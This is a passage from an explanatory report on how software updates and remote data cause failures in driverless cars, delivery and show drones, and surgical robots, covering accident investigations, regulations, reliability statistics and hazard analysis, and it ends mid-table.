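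This leaves a lot to the maker. Waymo's own engineers found the school-bus fault and tested the repair, and its Safety Board decided that the fault called for a recall. The board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, which is a sensible comparison, but one the company chose itself. Waymo left the form's separate space for the cause of the defect empty in both the school-bus and the work-zone filings, though it explained the causes elsewhere in them.

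A public recall is useful even after the repair is complete, because it lets outsiders see that the same kind of fault has come back, which an unannounced update would not. Without the June filing, outsiders would have found it harder to check Waymo's description of the November events as isolated.

### Permits and software rules

California has more control in advance. A company needs a DMV permit to test driverless cars and another to deploy them, and the permits set the conditions in which the cars may operate, such as the types of road. The company must apply before it expands those conditions. Paid rides need separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

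But the DMV does not approve every new version of the driving software. A company can change how its cars predict the behaviour of other traffic without needing a new permit, as long as the cars stay within the current permit's conditions. The department's strongest tool is to narrow or suspend the permit after something has gone wrong. Its November order also leaves the repair to Waymo. The company must show that the cars respond "reliably", but there is no published number of work zones they must handle correctly.

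United Nations Regulation 156, in force since 2021, deals with software updates directly. The European Union and Japan are among those that apply it, while the United States does not. Before a maker can get approval for a type of vehicle, it has to show an authority that it has a software update management system, meaning documented procedures for preparing and sending updates. The maker must:

- keep a record of which software versions each vehicle has, and identify the vehicles that an update will reach
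- protect updates against tampering
- assess whether an update affects safety or any feature that the authority has approved
- tell the vehicle's user what an update changes
- make sure that a vehicle returns to its previous software or a safe state if installation fails.

The maker has to go back to the authority before sending out an update that affects an approved feature. The records would help investigators establish which version a car was running when it crashed.

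But the regulation mainly covers how a company manages updates, and covers much less about how the vehicle drives afterwards. The manufacturer first assesses whether a change affects safety, and it can make an honest mistake. Even if Waymo's August 2025 release came from the right sender, installed correctly and was recorded accurately, the cars would still have driven past the school buses unless somebody had tested the new prediction method at a bus stop.

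## How does this go wrong in drones?

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's newest delivery drones shut off their motors in mid-air during tests of a software update. Amazon had begun commercial deliveries with this model a few weeks earlier. On 21 December, hundreds of drones took off for a light show in Florida without their final flight paths, and one hit a child.

### What stays on board and what arrives from outside

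A multicopter, a drone held up by several propellers, would tip over almost at once without correction, so stabilisation always happens on board. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure its motion hundreds of times a second, and the flight controller adjusts each motor to keep the drone level. The drone also estimates its position by combining these readings with air pressure, compass and satellite data. Some models add cameras or a lidar that measures the distance to the ground.

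The rest of the drone's data comes from people and servers. The drone usually receives its flight plan before take-off. Restricted-zone data marks airports and temporary closures, such as those around wildfires where firefighting aircraft are flying. Traffic information gives the positions of other aircraft, and software updates can change how the drone interprets all its other data.

### The Orlando light show

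Sky Elements, an American drone show company, planned to fly 500 drones of about one kilogram each over Lake Eola in Orlando. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, described the evening of 21 December 2024 in NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*:

1. About five drones did not accept their launch data. Staff worked on the Wi-Fi, and all 500 drones were on the network about five minutes before the show.
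2. Staff restarted the software on the whole fleet. All systems then showed green except on two drones, which staff removed.
3. The show started, but nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths. The layout of the show was also rotated 7 degrees from its intended position.
4. The drones rose in uneven layers. On the way to their first picture in the sky they shifted position and height, and some collided. Many fell, and one struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries.

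The drones had a virtual fence, a boundary meant to keep them away from the audience. The rotation had also brought this fence too close, and one of its distances was set to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1.

A small angle matters more the further a drone is from the centre of the show. At distance $r$, a rotation by an angle $\theta$ moves it by

$$2r\sin(\theta/2)$$

A 7-degree rotation moves a drone that is 100 metres from the centre of rotation by about 12 metres. The rotation probably did not cause the collisions by itself, because rotating a whole show leaves the distances between the drones unchanged. The missing file is a better explanation for the collisions. The rotation and the fence setting help explain how an out-of-control drone could reach the audience. The NTSB's report is preliminary and gives no probable cause.

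The checks before the show missed these problems, evidently because they tested whether each drone was connected and ready but not whether it had the right file. The fence could not reveal the rotation either, because it had rotated with the show.

The missing file would be easy to check for. Each drone could send back a short digital fingerprint of the flight path in its memory, and the control computer could block the launch until every fingerprint matched the approved version. This would not detect the rotation, since a drone can hold a perfect copy of a badly aligned plan. Someone has to compare the plan with the site to detect that, perhaps by placing one drone at a marked corner and checking whether the software shows it there.

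The pilot saw the collisions but let the show continue. He judged this safest, given the steps needed to pause it and the paths the drones would take on recovery. The remaining drones landed without further trouble, so he may well have been right. Sky Elements has since proposed more preparation time, extra training, and a senior pilot on call to verify each step. These measures are sensible, but a launch lock would work even when everyone is in a hurry.

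### The drones that shut off their motors

Amazon's MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers and then cruises like an aeroplane. On 16 December 2024, one was returning to land after dropping a package at a dummy house on the company's test range in Oregon. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut power to all six propellers and crashed. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same from 183 feet (56 metres).

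The drone's software had registered a landing that had not happened. The propellers stop on the ground as a safety feature, because they can injure anyone nearby, but here that feature relied on a wrong altitude reading. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update.

The update is much better established as a cause than the rain. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article that draws on NTSB documents, describes light rain and an update that made the lidar more prone to error in rain. DroneDJ (2025), also following Bloomberg, adds that the update had made the lidar more sensitive. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area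 that day. A weather station could have missed a light shower, but that is a guess.

The previous model, the MK27, had a backup. Two metal prongs under the drone, called squat switches, pressed inwards when it touched the ground. An unnamed person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. If each sensor wrongly reports a landing with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance of a false confirmation is

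$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, that is about three in a million. The same problem, such as mud, may well affect both prongs, so the real figure would be higher. But in mid-air, two working prongs would have outvoted a faulty lidar.

Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30, and it is unclear why. The new model drops packages from about 13 feet, so it no longer needs to land in customers' gardens. An Amazon spokesperson called the reporting misleading and said the company had found other ways to replicate the sensors. She also objected to the assumption that the old system would have prevented the crashes. Her objection is fair, since nobody can repeat the flights with the old parts. But whatever replaced the prongs did not keep the motors running that morning. Even without another sensor, software could have rejected a reading that showed the drone dropping 66 metres to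 the ground in an instant.

The crashes happened on a closed range, where trials are meant to expose such faults before release. Amazon later changed the system to use several sensor inputs, so that one bad lidar reading could not cause an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the updates in March 2025.

### A crane that was missing from the data

The best-documented delivery accident since then had a more ordinary cause. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), a copy of the factual report on the first drone, describes the first collision. Amazon's ground crew scanned the surroundings from a rooftop at about 6:58 a.m. and found no obstacles. Construction workers raised the crane to about 197 feet between 7:30 and 8:00. At 9:49, the first drone flew into it on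 a route planned at about 200 feet.

The company's information about obstacles was almost three hours old. It normally scanned for them twice a day, in the morning and around midday. If the scans are at 7 a.m. and noon, an obstacle that appears at a random time in between goes unrecorded for two and a half hours on average. This is the same problem as RoboEarth's record of a bottle that somebody had since moved, except that the drone had no working second check.

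The second crash seems easier to prevent than the first. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) shows that the second drone left the base at 9:56, seven minutes after the first had stopped sending data, and hit the crane two minutes later. A rule that holds all departures when a drone stops sending data would have kept the second drone on the ground. The crashes caused a battery fire, but nobody was hurt. The factual reports state no probable cause and do not explain why the drones' own sensors failed to prevent the collisions.

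Two later accidents seem to have no official findings. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, and the NTSB decided the event was too minor to investigate. Early in 2026, another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. FLYING reported an internal investigation by Amazon.

### What a drone does when it loses its link

If the drone receives no signal from the pilot or control centre for longer than the timeout, and any brief hover has not restored the link, it carries out an action chosen before take-off. It may continue its flight, keep hovering, return or land.

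Each of these can be wrong. Take a drone that carries blood samples 3 kilometres across a valley to a hospital.

When a drone loses contact with its control centre, continuing the flight is often sensible, because the whole route is stored on board and the authorities may already have approved it. But it is the wrong choice if an air ambulance is about to land at a hospital on the route. Staff at the control centre know about the air ambulance but can no longer tell the drone to stay away.

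Hovering gives the link time to recover, which helps if the interruption is brief. But if the drone has lost contact because it flew behind a hill, hovering keeps it there until the battery runs low, even though flying on another hundred metres might have restored the link.

A drone that returns when its link fails heads for a landing place its operator knows, but it may run out of battery on the way. Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres per second through the air, with a wind of 10 metres per second behind it on the way to the hospital. The outward trip takes two minutes at 25 metres per second. If the link fails near the hospital, the drone flies back against the wind at only 5 metres per second, which takes ten minutes. With eight minutes of battery left, it will come down somewhere in the valley.

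A drone that lands at once avoids a long unsupervised flight, but it may come down on a motorway. It can look for a clear spot with its own sensors, as Amazon's MK30 does in what the company calls a "safe contingent landing", but this can fail too. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a test in February 2025 in which staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and struck the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb and crashed.

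American regulators ask for evidence that a drone can cope with such failures. FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020), a proposal covering Matternet's delivery drone, called for a test of whether the pilot could regain control after losing the link. Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022), for a drone from Flirtey, requires tests to show that a probable failure will not make the drone go out of control or leave its permitted area. A test on an open range does not show which action is best over a particular motorway, so an operator can choose a different action for each stretch of the route.

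### When satellite positioning fails as well

Continuing, hovering over one spot and returning all require the drone to know where it is. Without satellites, it can still estimate its movement from its accelerometers, but their errors build up quickly. If an accelerometer has a constant error $b$, the position error after $t$ seconds is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$$

A constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared in a drone's measured acceleration puts its estimated position off by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. A camera that tracks the ground can slow this drift considerably, but it works poorly over water or in the dark.

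A drone without such a camera can usually stay level and hold its height, but the wind carries it along. Often its only option is then to land, and the landing is imprecise. A descent from 100 metres at 2 metres per second takes 50 seconds, during which a wind of 5 metres per second can carry the drone 250 metres. The virtual fence also stops being useful, because the drone cannot determine whether it is inside or outside.

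A false position can be worse than none, because a plausible signal does not trigger the software's fallback. Comparing sensors can expose a sudden jump, but an error that grows by half a metre per second is much harder to distinguish from wind or ordinary sensor error, and it reaches 60 metres after two minutes. Satellite signals that bounce off tall buildings can also shift the estimated position, even without deliberate interference.

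A drone can lose its link and satellite positioning together, because a jammer or a deep street between tall buildings can block both. If each is lost on one flight in 1,000, and one link failure in ten has a cause that blocks both, the drone loses both on about one flight in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as if the two failures were independent. An operator who plans to send the drone home after a link failure should therefore test that plan without satellite signals too.

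### How authorities rate the risk of a flight

Aviation authorities in Europe and elsewhere assess drone operations using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, a group of national aviation regulators. SORA gives each operation a score for the risk to people on the ground, a class for the risk of meeting other aircraft, and an assurance level based on the two. The example here uses version 2.5, published in 2024.

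A hypothetical delivery drone is 2 metres across, cruises at 30 metres per second, and flies 100 metres above a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre.

SORA's table gives a ground risk score of 6 to a drone that measures up to 3 metres across, flies no faster than 35 metres per second and stays over areas with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. The operator can subtract 1 by showing that most people will be indoors, under roofs that protect them, and another 1 by fitting a parachute with good enough test evidence. With both reductions, the final score is 4.

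**Air risk** classes run from a, where the drone will hardly ever meet a crewed aircraft, to d, for places such as the area around a busy airport. Low flights outside controlled airspace are usually class b over countryside and class c over towns, so this flight is class c.

**Assurance level.** The levels run from I to VI. A higher level means stricter demands on design, maintenance, training and evidence.

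| Final ground score | Air class a | Air class b | Air class c | Air class d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or less | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

A ground score of 4 and air class c give level IV. The parachute does not lower the level here, because a score of 5 would also give IV. If the operator can convince the authority that there is little enough air traffic for class b, the level falls to III with the parachute but stays at IV without it.

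Level III corresponds roughly to losing control once in 1,000 flight hours, and level IV to once in 10,000. A simple calculation shows why level III could be acceptable. Suppose a crash endangers anyone in a 65-square-metre area. At 2,000 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.13 people on average. If one in ten is outdoors and the parachute prevents nine deaths in ten, each crash kills 0.0013 people on average. One crash per 1,000 hours then means about one death in 770,000 flight hours.

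SORA usefully makes an operator write down the assumptions its safety depends on, but the assessment is reliable only if those assumptions hold. A light show over an empty lake gets a low ground score because nobody stands underneath. In Orlando, that would have been true only while the drones stayed over the lake. A software update can also change the crash rate, so thousands of good flight hours with the old version may be little evidence that the new one is safe. The ground score is based on one drone's size, speed and surroundings, so it does not rise when a thousand drones run the same software.

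### The American rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight

The United States does not yet have a general rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, so companies such as Amazon need individual exemptions or waivers. The FAA proposed a rule, known as Part 108, in August 2025, and the law required it to finish the rule by 7 December 2026. It missed that deadline, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). On 8 December, the White House office that checks federal regulations was still reviewing the final version, which it had received on 10 July, so the details may still change.

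The proposal covers drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), including their load, and fly at up to 400 feet, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* by Roberson, Inman and Yepez (2025). Manufacturers would declare to the FAA that a design, including its software, meets accepted technical standards. Much will depend on how thoroughly those standards require manufacturers to test later updates. The FAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025) also lists requirements for security, reporting and record keeping.

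A companion rule, Part 146, would regulate the companies that supply drones with data. The FAA would certify services that provide weather reports, airspace limits and hazard alerts, according to Commercial UAV News. These services would also compare planned routes before take-off to keep drones apart, and check during the flight whether each drone follows its plan. This would be useful because a drone's behaviour can currently depend heavily on a data supplier that no aviation authority has examined. A certified service still could not warn of hazards that nobody had reported to it, such as a crane.

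Many aircraft broadcast their position with equipment called ADS-B Out. The most disputed part of the proposed Part 108 rule would sometimes require pilots without this or similar equipment to give way to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position.

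The case for the proposal is that receiving a broadcast is much easier than spotting an aircraft with a camera. But AOPA's objection seems stronger when an aircraft has no transmitter. At 500 metres, a drone 2 metres across looks less than half as wide as the full moon. A pilot approaching it from there at 60 metres per second has about eight seconds to notice it and turn away.

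## How does this go wrong in medical robots?

*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial surgical robots at the lowest level of autonomy, where a surgeon controls every movement. A delivery drone, by contrast, chooses many of its own movements. Many surgical robot failures have nothing to do with remote data, and these provide a baseline for judging the newer risks that remote data adds.

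### Which medical robots need a network?

| Kind of machine | Who chooses the movements | Is a network needed during use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surgical robot with the surgeon in the room | The surgeon | No, a cable links the console to the arms |
| Surgery at a distance | A surgeon in another hospital | Yes, for every movement |
| Navigation system with learned software | The surgeon, by hand, with the help of a display | Usually not; scans and updates arrive beforehand |
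| Experimental robot that operates by itself | A learned model, under supervision | Not necessarily; the model can run on a computer in the room |
| Delivery or care robot | Onboard software, often with tasks from a server | Usually for new tasks, lifts and doors |

A bad update to conventional surgical robots or navigation systems could reach many hospitals, but losing the internet during an operation should not stop either from working.

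Hospital delivery robots usually use their own sensors to avoid people but get their jobs from a server, which is why the security flaws at Aethon and Pudu mattered. If the server fails, a likely result is that a patient's medicine gets stuck in a corridor. Care robots that lift or support people could do more direct harm because they touch the patient. Neither kind seems to have a public accident record comparable to the one for surgical robots, so nearly all the evidence comes from surgery.

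### Ordinary malfunctions

The FDA keeps a public database called MAUDE of suspected problems with medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) found 10,624 reports in it about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The table shows the main types of malfunction.

| Malfunction | Reports | With injury | With death |
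| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical sparks, or damaged covers on instruments | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moved or switched on or off unintentionally | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Lost or blurred picture | 275 | 18 | 0 |

Most of these are mechanical or electrical faults. Even the unintended movements, which sound most like a software problem, sometimes came from a broken cable. System errors and picture problems made up about 7% of all reports but 59% of the cases in which the team had to finish the operation without the robot.

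The newest comparable figures come from *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025). The da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, is the most widely used surgical robot. Hsieh and Huang found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, when surgeons performed an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations. That is about 420 reports per 100,000 operations, including 55.2 injuries, 3.1 deaths, 21.8 switches to another surgical method and 2.1 abandoned operations.

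Alemzadeh and colleagues had found an average of 83.4 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations since 2007. The new figure of 58.3 is 30% lower, but the reports are not enough to establish that surgery became safer.

### Why the reports do not give a rate

Let $p$ be the true number of events per operation and $q$ the share of events that somebody reports. Dividing the reports by the number of operations gives

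$$\frac{\text{reports}}{\text{operations}} = p \times q$$

and nobody knows $q$. It can also change. Alemzadeh and colleagues found about 550 reports per 100,000 operations a year between 2004 and 2011, but about 1,000 in 2013, while injuries and deaths stayed fairly steady. The robots may have broken down almost twice as often, but it is at least as likely that more people reported minor faults. The researchers themselves treat their counts as lower bounds.

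The two studies also seem to divide by different counts of operations. Alemzadeh and colleagues used American operations. The 15.9 million in the newer study must be close to a worldwide total, since UroToday (2025) reports about 1.8 million operations worldwide with the two main da Vinci models in 2022 alone. If problems at hospitals abroad are less likely to be recorded in an American database, including those hospitals' operations lowers the rate without any change in safety.

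Clinical studies give some idea of how far off the FDA reports may be. Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, pooled these studies and found that a malfunction forced a switch to another method in 0.09% of operations, or 90 per 100,000. This is about four times the figure from the FDA reports. But in the pooled studies, only about 10 injuries per 100,000 operations were attributed to malfunctions, while the reports contain 55. A report can describe any injury that happened while the robot was in use, even if the robot did not cause it. The FDA database therefore probably misses many malfunctions and includes many injuries that were not the robot's fault.

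Comparisons between models have the same problem. Hsieh and Huang found that the da Vinci SP had 30 times the rate of reported injuries of the X and Xi models, but only six times the rate of reported deaths. The SP may be riskier, but surgeons may also use it for different operations or report its problems more readily.

Calculating a reliable rate of problems requires a record of every operation, including the ones that went well. Intuitive has such records, and outsiders depend on the company for them. The study that UroToday describes used them to count error messages, abandoned operations and switches to other methods across all 1,835,192 procedures.

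### How delay affects a surgeon

A surgeon operating over a network sees the instrument move only after the command has reached the robot and the video has come back. If the instrument seems not to respond, the surgeon may push further and make it overshoot.

*Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* describes an experiment in which 34 people carried out four tasks with delays of 0, 70, 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. Some had no surgical experience, some had done only conventional keyhole surgery, and some had used surgical robots. They were measurably slower at 70 milliseconds than with no delay. There was no clear difference between 70 and 100 milliseconds, but their times kept rising with longer delays. The distance the instruments travelled followed a similar pattern.

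With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the people who had used surgical robots did at least as well as the other two groups did without delay. This suggests that practice can make up for a short delay, but doing better than people who have never operated is a low standard for a surgeon.

In *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested longer delays with a standard training exercise, in which the operator uses the robot to move small objects between pegs.

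| Network delay | Average time | Completion rate | Distance the instruments travelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 ms | 127 s | 100% | 124 cm |
| 300 ms | 148 s | 93% | 142 cm |
| 600 ms | 202 s | 68% | 188 cm |
| 900 ms | 280 s | 36% | 255 cm |

The average speed of the instruments fell only slightly, from 9.8 to 9.2 millimetres per second. The operators took longer mainly because they made more unnecessary movements, which in a patient would mean more chances to touch something by mistake. Judging by the statistics, there were only about nine runs per setting, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the trend is far too strong to be due to chance. The robot also has its own delay of about 150 milliseconds, so the operators probably experienced more lag than the table shows.

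The researchers tried to hide the delay with a virtual copy of the instruments that responds at once to the operator's hands. With a delay of 900 milliseconds, this cut the time by 13.6% and raised the completion rate to 50%. At 300 milliseconds, it cut the time by only 4%. The virtual instrument stayed within 2 millimetres of the real one near the point where the two had been aligned, but farther away the error reached 7.8 millimetres. That could mislead a surgeon working next to an artery, so the aid seems most useful for large movements that the surgeon then checks against the real picture.

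### A trial of surgery at a distance

Real networks can be much faster than that. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial of remote surgery. Five Chinese hospitals enrolled 72 patients who needed a prostate or part of a kidney removed. Half were assigned to a surgeon in another city, 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres away, and the rest to a surgeon on site.

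The average round-trip network delay was between 20.1 and 47.5 milliseconds, depending on the distance. That is below the shortest delay that slowed people in the 34-person experiment, although video processing adds to it. All 32 of the remote operations that took place succeeded, compared with 30 of 31 local ones. The one failure was a crushed cable, which staff found before the anaesthetic, and they postponed the operation by three days.

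The backups were a second network line, which could take over from the first, and a second console in the operating theatre, where a local surgeon could finish the operation.

This is encouraging, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial risk. If each remote operation had an 8.9% chance of failing, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing 32 successes in a row. The remote surgeons had each done more than 500 robotic operations, the medical teams judged their own success using set criteria, and some of the authors worked for the robot's manufacturer. The trial's standard was also fairly loose, since remote surgery could meet it with a success rate up to 10 percentage points lower than that of local surgery.

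Two smaller studies show why the backup is needed. *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports on six liver operations over 1,200 kilometres. During the last one, a network cable came loose and the operation stopped for about three minutes. The remote surgeon then continued, and the patient recovered. In the first of five operations described in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, a local cable also came loose, and the surgeon at the bedside took over. The network delay in that series was only about 12 milliseconds, so even a fast connection can be interrupted, possibly by a loose plug in the operating theatre.

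The need for a backup surgeon is also the main practical objection to remote surgery. Its supporters want to bring specialists to places that lack them, but all these patients had a surgeon nearby who could take over, so the results provide little evidence about hospitals without one. A local surgeon who can finish safely by a simpler method may be enough, and patients would still have a specialist for most of the operation. That arrangement would need testing, because taking over when something goes wrong may be much harder in a small hospital than in a large one.

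### A robot that clips and cuts by itself

In July 2025, a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported training a da Vinci robot to carry out part of a gallbladder removal without a surgeon steering it (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *SRT-H*, 2025). The robot had to clip the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, then cut between the clips.

The training data were recordings of people steering the robot through these steps on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. The *SRT-H* (2025) project page lists about 18,000 short demonstrations, while *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, gives roughly 16,000 from about 17 hours of recordings. In some demonstrations, the person deliberately made a mistake, such as missing a grasp, and then showed how to recover. This is a sensible way to address distribution shift, because a robot trained only on perfect demonstrations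 has no example to follow after its first mistake.

The system uses two models:

1. Every three seconds, a planning model looks at five recent camera images and chooses the next step, such as "grab gallbladder".
2. It also decides whether the robot needs to correct something. If so, it replaces the step with a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right.
3. A second model turns the chosen instruction and the current images into about two seconds of movement.

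The team tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, and it completed all 17 steps on each. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself an average of six times per procedure. In one case, it was about to put a clip across both tubes when the planning model corrected it.

Those corrections matter because errors accumulate over a long procedure. If each of 17 steps succeeded 97% of the time and nothing could be corrected, only

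$$0.97^{17} \approx 0.60$$

or 60% of procedures would succeed. Eight successes out of eight are impressive given this, but with so few trials the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31%, far more than a hospital would accept.

The experiment covered only the clipping and cutting, although ZME Science and others wrote that the robot removed gallbladders. A person loaded the clips and changed the tools. The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were smoother. It still worked well when the researchers used red dye to imitate blood, but dye does not hide a vessel the way continuing bleeding does. The organs also did not move as they would with a patient's breathing. The cameras on the robot's wrists were too bulky to fit through the small openings used in keyhole surgery.

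### From dead tissue to live animals

A separate team in Seoul has since tested a learned system on live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits, then had two robot arms perform the procedure on four other rabbits. The model ran on an on-site computer, so it needed no remote server, and it typically took 24 milliseconds to respond.

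The robot completed the procedure in three of the four rabbits, including the final cut with an electrically heated instrument. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the model acted, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. The model was in control for only 15 to 34 seconds per animal, after the surgeon had positioned the instruments.

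The surgeon also had to tell the model which phase of the operation it was in. The researchers had trained software to work this out from the video, but with the camera used in the live operations, its answer matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In simulation, the robot lifted the appendix in 81% of attempts when given the correct phase, but in only 31% when it relied on such software. This is the same kind of failure as the robot arm with the turned camera, but here an error could make the robot cut too early. As one of several safeguards against that, the electric current could flow only if, among other conditions, the cutting jaws were closed and an operator had enabled it.

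Developers can choose the worse of two such models if they test them only on recordings. The sensors on the instruments had different delays, and in the earlier recordings from dead rabbits, the depth reading lagged 325 milliseconds behind the angle reading. When the researchers trained a model without correcting this, it predicted the surgeon's recorded movements slightly better than the corrected model did. But in simulation it lifted the appendix in only 19% of attempts, compared with 81% for the corrected model. Delays in the training data can therefore cause harm even if the finished robot has a perfect connection.

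### Injuries reported after AI was added

Surgeons already use learned software in operations, though mostly to inform them rather than to move instruments. A Reuters investigation from February 2026, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), looked at what happened after makers added AI to devices used in surgery.

The main example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The system was on the market for about three years before 2021, and in that time the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The maker then added machine learning, and the FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports.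 Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about the position of an instrument. In one case, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. In two others, patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients are suing. One lawsuit says the product was "arguably safer" before the software changed, and another claims that the company accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent, which sold the system at the time, denies them. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury.

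The counts are a good reason to investigate, but they do not settle the dispute. Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in roughly four, or from fewer than three a year to about 25. If surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would hardly have changed, but Reuters does not give the number of operations. The lawsuits and publicity could also have prompted more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one event.

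It is also unclear which part of the software was involved. Acclarent said the AI recognises parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. The alleged errors mostly concern the location of the instruments, which may depend on other parts of the system. To establish the cause, investigators would need to know which version was running, whether the AI feature was on, where the screen showed the instrument and where it really was. Integra's argument from a lack of evidence is also weak if nobody has published that data.

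Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's list of products with AI. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming, but the others may have nothing to do with AI. Reuters's broader criticism is better supported: makers do not have to test most such devices on patients before selling them. They can often get a device authorised by comparing it with an older one, even one without AI.

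### Changing the software without a new application

A maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. For machine-learning software, this could mean a new application each time the maker retrains the model. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by letting the FDA approve certain changes in advance. The agency published its final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the summary in the Federal Register (2024), the plan should describe the intended changes and how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them. It also has to assess their benefits and risks.

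Take an invented example. A company sells navigation software that outlines the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, on a patient's scan. Its plan might work like this:

- **Permitted change:** The company may retrain the model with scans from new types of scanner.
- **Limits:** The software must keep the same purpose, the same group of patients and the same kind of output.
- **Tests:** Specialists outline the artery on 300 scans that the company never uses for training. The new version must find the artery in all of them and place its edge within 1 millimetre at least as often as the old version, for each type of scanner separately.
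- **Release:** If the new version passes, the company may send it to hospitals and must tell users what has changed. If it fails, the old version stays in use.

The company could not use this plan to let the software steer an instrument away from the artery, or to extend the software's use from adults to children. Either change would need a new application.

The number of scans matters as much as the pass mark. If the software finds the artery in all 300 scans, the company can be 95% confident that the software misses fewer than 1% of arteries in similar scans. If there were only 30 scans and it found the artery in all of them, the company could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 10%.

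The main strength of such a plan is that the company must commit to its tests before it knows the results, so it cannot pick whichever test the new version passes. This is stricter than California's arrangement for driverless cars. But the company still runs the tests itself, and they cover only the conditions somebody thought to include. The software that failed to recognise the phases of the rabbit operation could easily have passed a test on recordings from the old camera.

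## How is the risk assessed before and after release?

Tests can only reveal problems that somebody thought to look for, so engineers start with a hazard analysis, an organised search for ways a system could cause harm. Older methods mostly start with a broken part and trace its effects, so they are poorly suited to cases like Waymo's school-bus fault, where two features that worked well separately became dangerous together.

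### Four ways to install an update unsafely

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines the decisions that control a system. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then look for circumstances in which each control action would be dangerous. A control action can be a brake command or a decision by a company's release team.

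Suppose a company runs delivery robots in hospitals and wants to prevent injuries and late deliveries of medicine. One of its control actions is to install new behaviour from the cloud.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example | Safety requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not done when needed | A robot that was switched off misses a fix for its person detection and goes back to work | A robot without the latest safety fix drives slowly until it has installed it |
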